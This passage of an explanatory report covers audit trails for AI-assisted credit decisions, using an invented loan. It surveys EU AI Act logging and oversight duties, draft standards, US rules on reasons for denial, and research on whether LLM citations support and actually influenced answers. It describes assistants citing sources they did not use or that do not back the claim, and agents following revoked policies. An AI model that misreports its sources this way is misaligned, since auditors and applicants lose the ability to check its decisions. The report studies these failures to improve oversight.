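Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Janssen argues that a log can satisfy the letter of Article 12 and still fall short of Article 14, because a log that lacks the information needed to answer the question at issue cannot show that anyone was able to oversee that decision. If the loan officer's screen showed only "decline, ratio below minimum",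 the officer had no way to notice that the minimum came from a draft. Janssen's reading of what oversight needs is persuasive, but Article 14 itself does not list any fields to record.

### How long must the bank keep the log?

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The *Article 19* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu already lists the new start dates. Each duty covers only the logs that the provider or deployer controls, so it may not cover the part of the trail that a supplier holds.

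Six months is a short time to keep the logs of a loan decision. An applicant who learns a year later that a hundred similar businesses had the same experience may find that the log has been deleted. The provider must keep the general technical documentation for ten years, so, as Mahale points out, the description of the system is kept twenty times as long as the record of what it did.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page includes a separate rule for financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance. They must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, so that law will probably determine how long they keep them. The same article treats these institutions as having met their duty to monitor the system if they follow their existing governance rules, which may be efficient, although those rules were not written with language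 models in mind.

A national authority can demand the logs once these duties apply. It will receive whatever the provider chose to record.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of an Annex III system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

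For a sole trader, an adequate answer might be that the assistant calculated a ratio of 1.15, compared it with the required 1.20 and recommended a decline, which a loan officer then approved. To give that answer truthfully, the bank needs to know which policy version the assistant applied and what the officer did, but Article 12 doesn't require it to record either. Mahale notes that the right does not extend to how the system produced its output, so the bank need not explain why the search returned a draft.

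It is debatable whether anyone can use this right yet. Mahale holds that it has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not change Article 86. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) likewise gives that date for provisions that were neither already in force nor postponed. On this reading, people can demand explanations for sixteen months before anyone has to keep the logs that support them.

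A weakness of this reading is that Article 86 covers decisions based on a high-risk system, and the amendment also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 111(2), taken literally, also exempts the operators of every credit system now in service until the system's design changes significantly after December 2027. A bank would be unwise to rely on either reading. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already entitles individuals to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions, though a credit refusal that an officer genuinely reviewed may fall outside this right.

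### What the draft standards add

The Act leaves the detail missing from Article 12 to technical standards. Once the EU publishes a reference to a "harmonised" standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. But the Commission's request for a logging standard gives the standard's drafters little guidance. Mahale quotes the request's whole specification, which asks only that the standard cover all the elements of Article 12.

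The drafters have still gone further than the request. The two relevant documents are ISO/IEC 24970, the international technical specification, and prEN 18229-1, the European standard that ties such work to the Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Logging for AI systems generally | Logging to meet Article 12 |
| Latest reported stage | Final draft, as of June 2026 | Public enquiry, which closed on 20 August 2026 |
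| Planned European publication | 14 June 2027 | 30 May 2027 |

If the planned dates hold, providers will have about six months with the finished texts before the duties begin.

The European Committee for Standardization's (CEN's) draft *AI trustworthiness framework* sets out how providers should choose events to log for each of Article 12's purposes, and how they should store and protect the logs. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, which could cover a missing approval at the bank that an ordinary log would not record. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

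But the draft describes traceability in terms of the AI system. Logs should allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and operated within its intended purpose. "Version" here means the version of the AI system, so an assistant running the right software could pass that test even if it used the wrong credit policy.

The international draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence – AI system logging*, is closer to the needs of a loan audit. It groups the triggers for logging into operation (errors, unusual inputs, user requests and their outcomes), automated monitoring (attacks, bias, drift in the model's behaviour) and human oversight. Logs may hold inputs, outputs, decisions and annotations, and the draft gives a user's override as an example of an event. It also requires entries to be relevant to the system's purpose, necessary to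 manage risk and, where feasible, traceable to one another.

According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, Clause 8 requires each log to contain error codes and severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalations, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. This information suits an engineer investigating a fault. The loan assistant's blocked first attempt might appear as a failed operation followed by a retry, but VDE's summary includes no requirement for the bank to record that a draft policy caused it.

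The international draft requires the technical documentation to explain and justify the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which to log. This is perhaps the most useful requirement for an auditor. If the bank leaves policy versions out of its logs, it has to defend that choice in writing, and the auditor can dispute it before a complaint arises.

### Recording what passes between people and the system

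Another criticism is that event logs mainly record what the machine does. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and AI systems, such as when nobody is sure who should do a check, a reviewer approves without reviewing, or a misunderstanding goes uncorrected. A complete log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors can miss all of these. The paper proposes a minimum record with six elements, which would apply to the loan roughly as follows.

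| Element | What the bank might record |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | When the decision passed from the assistant to the loan officer |
| Declared and observed role | The assistant officially advises, but officers accept 99% of its declines |
| Oversight checkpoints | Where the officer could have stopped the decline, and whether the officer did any checking there |
| Repair episodes | The policy check blocked the first recommendation, and the assistant tried again |
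| Grounding signals | Signs that the officer and the assistant were working from the same accounts and policy |
| Final decision ownership | The named officer who owns the decline |

The second row goes beyond the fields listed for a single decision, because only records of many loans can show that an adviser has in effect become the decision-maker. A bank could calculate the figure from approvals it already stores.

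The paper illustrates the schema with an artificial hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. These examples show that the fields would have been informative, but not that companies can collect them reliably. "Grounding" in particular looks hard to log.

The paper's legal claim is weaker than its practical one. It says ordinary logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 in high-risk work that people and AI do together. But the only human involvement that Article 12 expressly requires a system to record is the verification of biometric matches. Since that specific wording requires no interaction data from a lender, it would be odd if the general wording required six kinds. The schema fits better as evidence for Article 14, which concerns whether people could oversee the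 system.

### Reasons for a denial in the United States

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a denial. The lender must state the specific principal reasons for the denial or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not sufficient.

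So a letter declining the loan because the applicant "did not meet credit policy version 7" would not satisfy the US requirement, though an auditor would want that reference. The bank would have to write something like "cash flow is too low relative to debt payments". The reason must also be the one the bank actually relied on. If the assistant declined the loan because of the applicant's industry, a letter citing cash flow would be inaccurate even if its arithmetic was right. A bank cannot be sure of its reasons unless its records connect the decision to the factors behind it, and in this respect the US duty requires more of the loan record than Article 12 does.

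The duty to give reasons also covers businesses. Those with revenues of $1 million or less receive broadly the same protection as consumers, though the lender may give the notice orally. A larger business must ask in writing for written reasons. The invented applicant has a right to reasons in the United States whether it is a person or a company, while in the EU a company probably has none under the AI Act. Lenders must keep applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months for consumers and generally 12 months for smaller businesses.

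The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 stating that a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The Bureau can withdraw this guidance, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so a bank should not treat a change in the guidance as permission to give vague reasons.

### Canada and Singapore

Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), sets out its expectations for managing models, including AI, in Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI expects federally regulated banks and insurers to keep an inventory of their models and to document each model's purpose, data, limitations, approval and monitoring, with more rigour where the risk is greater.

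The guideline applies to the loan assistant whether the applicant is a consumer or a business. An auditor could use the records it requires to find out who approved the assistant and what limits they set. But these records describe the model, and the guideline does not require an evidence file for each loan, so a bank could keep an excellent inventory and still be unable to show which policy version it applied to this applicant.

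The 2026 Singapore Consensus imposes no duties. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe it as a scientific consensus on research priorities, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and "not a policy document". Its companion report on AI agents lists auditability among ten principles for managing risk, alongside traceable identity, legibility and human oversight. The bank could adopt these principles for any applicant in any country, but an applicant could not enforce them. The principles also do not specify how mature each practice is, though Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some are well established and others are still being researched.

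## Do source citations show what supports a decision?

A source citation points from a claim to the document, and ideally the passage, that should support it. Assistants that use retrieval usually write citations along with their answers. Suppose the invented bank's assistant writes that the applicant's debt-service ratio is 1.15 and cites page 12 of the applicant's audited accounts. Before treating the citation as evidence for the ratio, an auditor has to check that the page exists, is the right page, supports the claim, and influenced what the assistant wrote.

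### Testing one citation

| Test | How the bank could check | Result for the 1.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Look up the document and page in the loan file | Pass: the accounts are in the file and have a page 12 |
| Right passage | Compare the page with the subject of the claim | Pass: page 12 gives last year's cash flow, 115,000 |
| Support | Read the page and ask whether the claim follows from it | Fail: the page does not give the debt payments, so the ratio does not follow |
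| Influence | Change 115,000 to 125,000 on the page and run the assistant again | Pass only if the ratio changes to 1.25 |

A citation that passes the influence test can still fail the support test. The assistant may well have taken the 115,000 from page 12, but calculating the ratio also requires the 100,000 of debt payments from the loan ledger and dividing one figure by the other.

It is harder to notice when a cited source supports the answer but played no part in producing it. Suppose the assistant copied the cash flow of 115,000 from the applicant's own form, then cited the accounts because they gave the same figure. The figure is still correct, but if the bank later discovers that such forms are unreliable, it will not know that this decision depended on one.

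The tests also differ in how much work they take. Software can look up a page number with very little computation. Testing support requires a reader, or a model acting as one, and testing influence requires running the assistant again, probably several times.

### Citations that exist but lack support

In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) measured separately whether cited evidence exists and whether it supports the output in a banking task. Software that monitors transactions for money laundering raises many false alarms, so an analyst first decides whether to dismiss each alert, keep monitoring the customer or escalate the case. In their system, a search collects policy guidance, customer details, transactions and similar past cases, each with an identifier. A language model then recommends one of the three actions and cites the identifiers. A program checks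 the output and sends it back for repair if it cites an identifier that does not exist or gives amounts that conflict with the evidence. The full system also makes small changes to the case, such as removing a suspicious counterparty or a cited document, and checks that the recommendation and its reasons change accordingly.

Banks rarely share real transaction data, so the study used synthetic data. The main dataset, SynthAML10, has over 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts, generated from a statistical model of one bank's confidential data. A simulator called AMLSim supplied transactions with known laundering patterns. The researchers used the earliest 70% of alerts for training, the next 10% for tuning and the latest 20% for testing, so that no method could learn from later alerts. They tried a large language model and a smaller one but did not name either. They compared their full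 system with simple rules, two conventional machine-learning methods, a language model alone, and a version with retrieval but without the tests that change the case.

| Measure | Model alone | With retrieval | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation validity | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Appropriate response to the removal of cited evidence | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

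Citation validity is the share of cited identifiers that appear in the evidence the search supplied. Evidence support is the share of sentences whose names and numbers appear in the evidence they cite.

Evidence support matters more to an auditor than validity does. High validity is nearly guaranteed once a program rejects unknown identifiers, so the 0.98 mostly confirms that the program works. A false identifier also does limited harm, because anyone who looks it up will find nothing. An unsupported citation leads to a real document on the right subject, and only a careful reader will notice that the claim isn't in it. Retrieval raised validity to 0.96 but left about one sentence in six without support, and the full system left about one in eight. If the full system's failures were independent, an eight-sentence rationale would be fully supported only about 36% of the time.

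Even the score of 0.88 may be too high, because the measure looks for names and numbers in the cited evidence, whatever the sentence says about them. "The ratio of 1.15 exceeds the minimum of 1.20" would count as supported if the evidence contained both numbers. Torres and colleagues call the measure an imperfect proxy and say that expert review would be stronger. The 0.62 for the model alone is hard to interpret, since that version had no retrieved evidence to check its citations against. The researchers also wrote the policy documents for the experiment, and a real bank's policies are likely to be longer and messier.

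### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose separate scores for whether a reader can trace a claim and whether its source supports it. Their subject is deep research agents, which search many sources and write long reports with citations, but the formulas apply to any answer that makes claims:

PCov = |{c ∈ C : π(c) is complete}| / |C|

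PSnd = (1/|P|) Σ 1[v(c, s) > τ], summed over all pairs (c, s) in P

CTran = |D| / |K|

Provenance coverage (PCov) is the share of claims in the answer that a reader can trace to their sources. C is the set of all claims in the answer, and π(c) is the path from claim c back through any reasoning steps to its sources. Provenance soundness (PSnd) is the share of citation pairs that score above a threshold τ. Each pair in the set P consists of a claim and one source it cites, and the function v scores how strongly the source implies the claim, from 0 to 1. Contradiction transparency (CTran) is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reported, where K is the set of all such conflicts and D is the set it reported.

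Suppose the loan assistant's answer makes four claims, and treat the calculator's stored record as a source:

| Claim | Source cited | Traceable? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow was 115,000 | Page 12 of the accounts | Yes | Yes |
| The ratio is 1.15 | The calculator's record | Yes | Yes |
| The minimum is 1.20 | The introduction to version 7 | Yes | No, the introduction gives no minimum |
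| The applicant's trade is shrinking | None | No | No citation to test |

Coverage is 3/4, or 0.75. Two of the three citation pairs hold, so soundness is 2/3, or about 0.67. The claim about the minimum counts towards coverage because it has a traceable source, even though that source does not support it. This shows why the paper calls coverage "necessary but insufficient".

Suppose the sources conflict twice. The draft of version 8 gives a minimum of 1.10 instead of 1.20, and the applicant's form gives a cash flow of 125,000 instead of 115,000. A note attached to the answer mentions only the draft, so the contradiction transparency score is 1/2. The formula gives both conflicts the same weight, but the omitted one is the serious one, because a cash flow of 125,000 would give a ratio of 1.25 and the applicant would pass.

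The soundness formula has a more awkward problem with the ratio because it tests each source separately. If the assistant had cited the accounts and the ledger for the 1.15, neither document alone would imply the ratio, so both pairs would fail. Only one of the answer's four pairs, the one for the cash flow, would then hold, and soundness would drop to 0.25 even though the two documents together fully support the ratio. A bank using this measure should test each claim against all its cited sources at once, or require the assistant to cite the calculator's record.

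The scores are easy to confuse, even in the paper's own illustration, which gives a soundness of 0.25 for an answer with three claims. The figure's caption explains this as one valid citation pair out of four, which fits the formula. The main text explains it as one traceable claim out of four, but that would measure coverage, and the answer has only three claims. Contradiction transparency also depends on someone other than the assistant finding all the conflicts. An assistant that supplied the list of conflicts itself would score 1 even if it overlooked one.

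Rasheed and colleagues also explain why a search often returns a related passage that does not support the claim. Most retrieval software ranks passages by how similar they are to the query. A passage that sets the minimum at 1.20 and one that sets it at 1.10 use nearly the same words, so the software ranks both highly. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that better models will not solve this. That seems too strong, since the bank can add a separate check of whether a passage implies the claim, and their own scheme relies on such a check.

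### Quoting is easier than inferring

The assistant can copy the cash flow of 115,000 from the accounts, but it has to infer the ratio of 1.15, so the two figures need different kinds of support. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to label every sentence it writes with the source document, the source sentence and the way the answer uses it. They define three uses. A quotation copies the source with at most small changes. A compression shortens or summarises one or more source sentences. An inference draws a conclusion that the source sentences logically support but do not state.

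They compared their model with 14 others on questions with known source sentences. A language model graded the labels from 0 to 5, and three human raters did the same for a sample of 200 questions.

| Model | Grader | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | Language model | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |
| GenProve | Human raters | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
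| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human raters | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |

Part of this gap comes from the grading. If the reference answer contains an inference and the model labels none of its sentences as inference, it scores zero for inference, even if it cites the right sentence but labels the link a compression. GenProve also learned these labels from training examples, whereas the other models had only instructions and one example. The scores show that models are poor at recognising and documenting their own inferences, but not that the inferences were wrong.

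The gap still matters for the loan because the assistant's citations are likely to be weakest where it makes the decision. The cash flow and the minimum are quotations, but the ratio, the finding that it is too low and the recommendation to decline are inferences. The bank can avoid the problem for arithmetic by storing the calculation, which any program can repeat, but it cannot do this for a judgement such as "the applicant's trade is shrinking".

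In the same experiment, citing the right passage was much harder than citing the right document. The researchers used F1, which combines the share of a model's citations that are correct with the share of the correct citations that it gives. GenProve scored 92.43 out of 100 when only the document had to match, but 51.21 when the sentence and the type of use also had to match. So at the bank, a citation to "credit policy, version 7" is much more likely to be right than a citation to a particular clause, but it is much less useful if the policy is eighty pages long.

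### Audits of research tools

Researchers have audited citations most thoroughly in tools that search the web. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and Laban, 2025) splits answers into statements and builds two tables, one showing which sources each statement cites and the other showing which sources support it. Comparing the tables shows where the citations are wrong. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems tested, and the deep research tools still made many statements that their sources did not support.

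A newer audit, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), found similar figures. It tested 14 models on research questions and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was about the right subject, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the factual check. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result and GPT-5 Mini the worst.

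More searching made support worse. The researchers varied the limit on how many times two of the models could use their tools:

| Model | Factual support with 2 tool calls | With 10 | With 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 46% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 74% | 58% |

Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts from different pages as the number of pages grows. Their method may exaggerate the failures because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage, when the citation may belong only to the last one. A language model also did the grading, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements.

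*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other audits with different results. In one, accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. The audits differ in their questions, models and definitions of support, so no single rate describes these tools. They also concern the open web, whereas the loan assistant works with a few documents that the bank controls. Its situation is closer to the case with two tool calls, where about one citation in five still failed the factual check.

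Errors can also enter when one model passes information to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined three open-source research systems in which several models work together. In the two systems with stronger models, the main failure was wrong citations by the model that coordinates the others. The system with a smaller model invented information at every stage. So if the bank has one model summarise the accounts and another write the recommendation, it should check the citations in the recommendation even if it has already checked the summary.

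### Did the cited document influence the answer?

The most direct test of influence is to change the documents and run the model again. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, give a model ten retrieved documents, record its answer and citations, and then repeat the question ten times with a different document missing each time. They score the influence of each document as

φ = 0.8 Δa + 0.2 Δc

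Here Δa measures how much the words of the answer changed and Δc how much the list of citations changed. Each is 1 minus the number of items the two versions share divided by the number of distinct items in both. A document counts as influential if its φ is at least the median for that question, subject to a minimum. Each document then gets one of four verdicts:

| | Influential | Not influential |
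|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

At the bank, "uncited influential" would be the most worrying verdict. If the assistant cites only version 7 but changes its recommendation when the draft of version 8 is missing, the draft affected the decision but the citations don't show it.

The researchers ran a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,405 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It answered 53.53% correctly and scored 71.55% for citation fidelity, which compares the titles it cited with the titles the benchmark lists as correct. Neither figure measures influence, because the removal test needs 11 runs per question and the researchers switched it off for the full set. Their influence results come from individual examples, and they describe one of these.

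The question in that example is whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents it should have. The removal test labelled one of them "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation". The test also labelled seven of the uncited documents influential and one of low influence. Faizan and Alharthi call this mismatch the citation-influence gap.

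The example is weaker than it looks, because removing the "hallucinated" source also changed the output a great deal, though less than removing most of the others did. The average influence score across the ten documents was 0.97, and no document can score above 1, so the lowest score must have been at least 0.65. Because the threshold is the median score, roughly half the documents will count as influential even if none matters much.

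The score also counts changes of wording. Suppose the loan assistant answers "Decline, ratio 1.15" and cites the accounts, the ledger and version 7. Without version 7, it answers "Approve, ratio 1.15" and cites the draft instead. Two of the four distinct words and two of the four distinct citations match, so φ = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50. If only an irrelevant leaflet is removed, it answers "Refuse because coverage is 1.15" with the same citations as the original answer. Only one of seven distinct words matches, so φ = 0.8 × 6/7, or about 0.69. The harmless rewording therefore scores higher than the reversed decision. A bank could avoid this by comparing the recommendation, the ratio and the minimum rather than the words.

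Removal is also a weaker test when two documents contain the same fact. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines influence as whether removing information changes the answer, and acknowledges that information which merely reinforces an answer will count as having no influence. If the accounts and the applicant's form both give the cash flow as 115,000, removing either one leaves the ratio at 1.15. ProvenAI could then label the accounts a "hallucinated citation", although they exist, support the figure and may be where the assistant found it.

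Replacing a value gives a clearer result than removing a document. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took answers containing a number, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They changed the number in every passage and asked the question again. A model that gave the new number had used the passages, while one that repeated the old number had relied on what it learned in training. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from training. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims still had a citation.

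These rates depend on the size of the change. One model's rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. They also corrected an early version of the test, which had left the old value in the passages' titles and so roughly doubled the rates. The largest of the six models has 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading commercial models. About a quarter of that model's records contained the altered value, the true value and an objection that the source seemed wrong. A stronger model might produce such records more often, which would make the test harder to interpret.

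The bank could use replacement in two ways. It could change the minimum of 1.20 everywhere, including in headings, to learn whether the figure came from the policy or from training. A model could easily produce 1.20 from memory because it is a common minimum in lending. The bank could also change the cash flow figure in the accounts, but not in the form, to learn which document supplied it. A new ratio of 1.25 would point to the accounts, and an unchanged 1.15 would point to the form. This second test is less certain because it creates a conflict between documents that agreed in the original run.

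Abbas and colleagues argue that checking whether a cited passage supports an answer can never reveal that the answer came from memory, because the model picks a citation that agrees with what it has already written. This is right for ordinary use, but their experiment demonstrates it poorly because the altered passages no longer agreed with the remembered answers. In one model, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the claimed number, yet the support checker did no better than chance at telling them from the other claims. The checker missed the changed numbers, which comparing the digits would have caught. A bank should therefore compare figures exactly and use a language model only to judge the surrounding words.

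They also looked for a way to detect answers from memory without altering any documents. The best signals came from comparing the model's confidence in the disputed value with and without the passages, but fewer than half of the claims flagged this way came from memory. The signals mostly showed whether a fact was in the model's memory, and a model can still take such a fact from the passages.

### True claims with no passage to cite

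One objection to all these tests is that a claim can be true even if no passage states it. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, measured how often this happens with knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between two things, such as a country and its capital. They deleted some links, had language models fill the gaps while answering questions, and checked each new link against the deleted ones to see whether it was correct. They then searched 6,040 Wikipedia articles for a passage supporting each new link.

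Between 76% and 96% of the correct links had no supporting passage. Some of these were technical entries that nobody would write in a sentence, some concerned obscure subjects, and others combined facts from several places. In one setting, about 4% of both correct and incorrect links had support, so support did not help distinguish them.

Kang and colleagues counted a passage only if it named both things and stated the link between them. They did not combine passages or search tables, and they acknowledge that combining evidence could shrink the gap. The loan's ratio would fail the same test, since no single page contains 1.15 or both 115,000 and 100,000.

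The study shows that a missing citation is poor evidence that a claim is false, but this doesn't mean a system should accept claims without support. The researchers built a system that searches for evidence and leaves a gap if it finds none. Between 24% and 50% of the links it rejected were correct, depending on the dataset, but it answered about as many questions correctly as a system that accepted everything. The rejected links were mostly unnecessary, because 91% to 97% of the two systems' correct answers did not depend on an unsupported link.

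A loan decision can't leave out uncited claims as easily as an encyclopaedia can. If the assistant discarded the cash flow because it had no citation, it could not calculate the ratio. But the bank also has more to cite than an encyclopaedia does, because it controls its own records. Even if no document states that the applicant has never missed a payment, a query of the ledger that returns no late payments supports the claim, and the bank can store the query with its result. If a loan officer knows from a phone call that the applicant's largest customer has closed, the bank can record this as the officer's statement, with a name and a date. The bank should label any claim that still has no source "unsupported", so that the auditor knows nobody has shown it to be true or false.

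## How should a record identify the policy behind a decision?

The invented applicant's ratio of 1.15 is below the 1.20 minimum in version 7 of the credit policy but above the 1.10 minimum in the draft of version 8, so the applicant would be declined under version 7 and approved under the draft. An auditor could confirm every figure, repeat the division and find no error in either case. The record has to identify the policy as precisely as the cash flow, because both are inputs to the decision.

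"Credit policy" fits both versions. "Credit policy, version 7" is better, but it leaves the auditor to search a long document and find out whether anyone had approved it. A usable reference names the rule, its version, its approval status, its scope and the authority that issued it. For the loan, with some further invented details, it might look like this:

| Part of the reference | Entry for the loan | Error it would expose |
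|---|---|---|
| Rule | Clause 4.2, minimum debt-service ratio | The assistant used the minimum from another clause |
| Version | 7 | The assistant used an older or newer text |
| Approval status | In force on the day of the decision | The assistant used a draft or a withdrawn policy |
| Scope | Term loans to small businesses | The assistant used a rule for another kind of loan |
| Issuing authority | The bank's credit committee | The assistant treated a manager's memo as policy |

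*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same list for government documents. Two such texts can be nearly identical even though one has expired or applies only in a neighbouring city, and a passage may not state whether it is still in force. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes ordinary retrieval as finding the context c that best fits a query q, using the probability p(c | q). Version-aware retrieval uses p(c | q, v), where v is the version.

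Wang, Jin and their co-authors built a system that stores each document's dates, status and scope as separate fields, and removes documents that don't apply before it ranks the rest. At the bank, this would keep the draft from reaching the assistant. A wrong entry in a field could remove the right document, so the system excludes documents based only on fields it has extracted with enough confidence.

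They compared this system, which their company sells, with Google's Gemini File Search on 200 questions about some 73,000 Chinese government documents. Theirs scored 97.7 out of 100 and Google's scored 88.1. The gap is weak evidence about version filtering in particular, because the two systems also use different models and indexes. Up to 4 of the 9.6 points come from eight questions on which Google's service gave no answer or no citation. But Google's service also made at least one error of scope. When asked for a prefecture's housing targets, it cited 35 documents and gave figures for counties.

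An assistant can still follow a revoked policy even when the database records that it was revoked. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five memory systems for AI agents with a revoked policy and its replacement. Two of the systems returned both policies, one of these systems only under a non-default setting, and ranked the revoked policy higher in every scenario. The models that read the results received each policy's text without its status, and they chose the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. Similarly, if the bank labels version 8 "draft" in its database but sends the assistant only the passage, the assistant won't see the label.

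A precise reference also narrows what the bank can claim. Zhao starts from a company's statement that a person approves every external email. The version an auditor can check is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the company in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. This leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch. Similarly, the bank might replace "our assistant follows the credit policy" with the less impressive but testable claim that "every recommendation on a small-business term loan in March applied clause 4.2 of version 7".

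The reference can be short. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* uses a single string for the policy and version, such as AI-GOV-07@v1.3. The bank could write CREDIT-4.2@v7 in each loan record and keep the policy's status, scope and authority in a policy register, as long as the string always leads to the same entry.

### When can an auditor attribute a decision to a policy?

Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, turn that proviso into a formal proposition. It concerns specifications, which are rules written so that software can check them. Let F be a specification, v(F) its version identifier, and A(d) the audit record of a decision d made under F. The proposition relies on two conditions:

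- Traceability, in a narrower sense than usual: the record A(d) of every decision made under F contains v(F).
- Governability: v(F) leads to preserved text, written F_v, and to a responsible authority.

If and only if both conditions hold, an auditor can attribute any incident under F to the version that authorised it or failed to forbid it.

The proof treats attribution as two lookups, from the record to the identifier and from the identifier to the text:

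A(d) → v(F) → F_v

If the record of the decline contains "version 7", and the policy register returns the text of version 7 and the name of the credit committee, the auditor can attribute the decline to version 7.

For the reverse direction, assume that one condition fails. If traceability fails, at least one decision's record has no version identifier. An auditor who starts from that record has nothing to look up, and can attribute the decision only with evidence from outside the audit trail, such as an email about which policy was in use. If governability fails, the record may contain "version 7", but the bank has since saved another version over the same file. The auditor can then find the version identifier but not the policy it referred to.

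Kumar and Jha acknowledge that the proof follows immediately from the definitions. The proposition is also worded too strongly. It rules out attributing any decision when the conditions fail, but the proof rules this out only for decisions whose own lookups fail. For example, a bank that forgot to record the version for one afternoon can still attribute the rest of the year's decisions.

A more serious limit is that the proof assumes the decision was made under F. Suppose the assistant applied the draft but wrote "version 7" in its answer. If the bank copied that label into the record, both lookups would succeed and lead the auditor to the wrong policy. The identifier should therefore come from the software that enforces the rule, not from the model. In Kumar and Jha's proposed architecture, a separate program checks each of the agent's tool calls against the specification and logs the version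 it used. They are building a prototype called CARMA, for agents that load data into company databases, but have not yet reported measurements.

One of their example specifications, for a system that advises doctors on doses, shows what the second lookup could return. It names a clinical safety committee as its authority, requires two named officials to sign off each release, and sets a seven-year retention period for audit records. A bank that adopted such a period would have to keep each policy text for at least as long as the decisions that refer to it, or its oldest records would contain version numbers for policies it could no longer look up.

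### Citing the policies that govern, and only those

A decision may depend on several rules, and the system may omit some of them or cite others that have no authority over it. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, proposes a test for both problems. Let G be the set of records that are in force, authoritative and applicable to the case, and let C be the set that the system cites as governing its decision. The citations are sound if every cited record governs the decision (C ⊆ G). If justifying the decision requires every governing record, the citations are complete when they include them all (G ⊆ C).

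Suppose two clauses of version 7 govern the loan, one setting the minimum ratio and one defining cash flow.

| Records cited | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Both clauses of version 7 | Yes | Yes |
| The minimum ratio only | Yes | No |
| Both clauses and the draft of version 8 | No | Yes |
| The draft only | No | No |

Soundness in this sense is different from citation support. A citation to the draft for the minimum of 1.10 is supported, because the draft gives that figure, but it is not sound, because nobody has approved the draft.

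Salas built MATRIX, a system to track these relations. A language model interprets the documents and selects the ones that apply. Conventional software then records the selection, along with each policy's version and status, in a log that it can add to but not rewrite. It also links later work to the policies and facts behind it. The software checks that a selected record came from the search, but not that the selection was correct, so if the model picks the wrong policy, MATRIX will record that policy.

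Salas's Study 1 used five invented scenarios and 13 institutional records. In three of the scenarios one policy governed, and in the other two none did. Those two were a harmless internal theme change and an unresolved proposal for high-impact use of biometrics. The remaining records were distractors, such as drafts, expired waivers and research notes. A small language model, Phi-4, worked through each scenario three times under each method.

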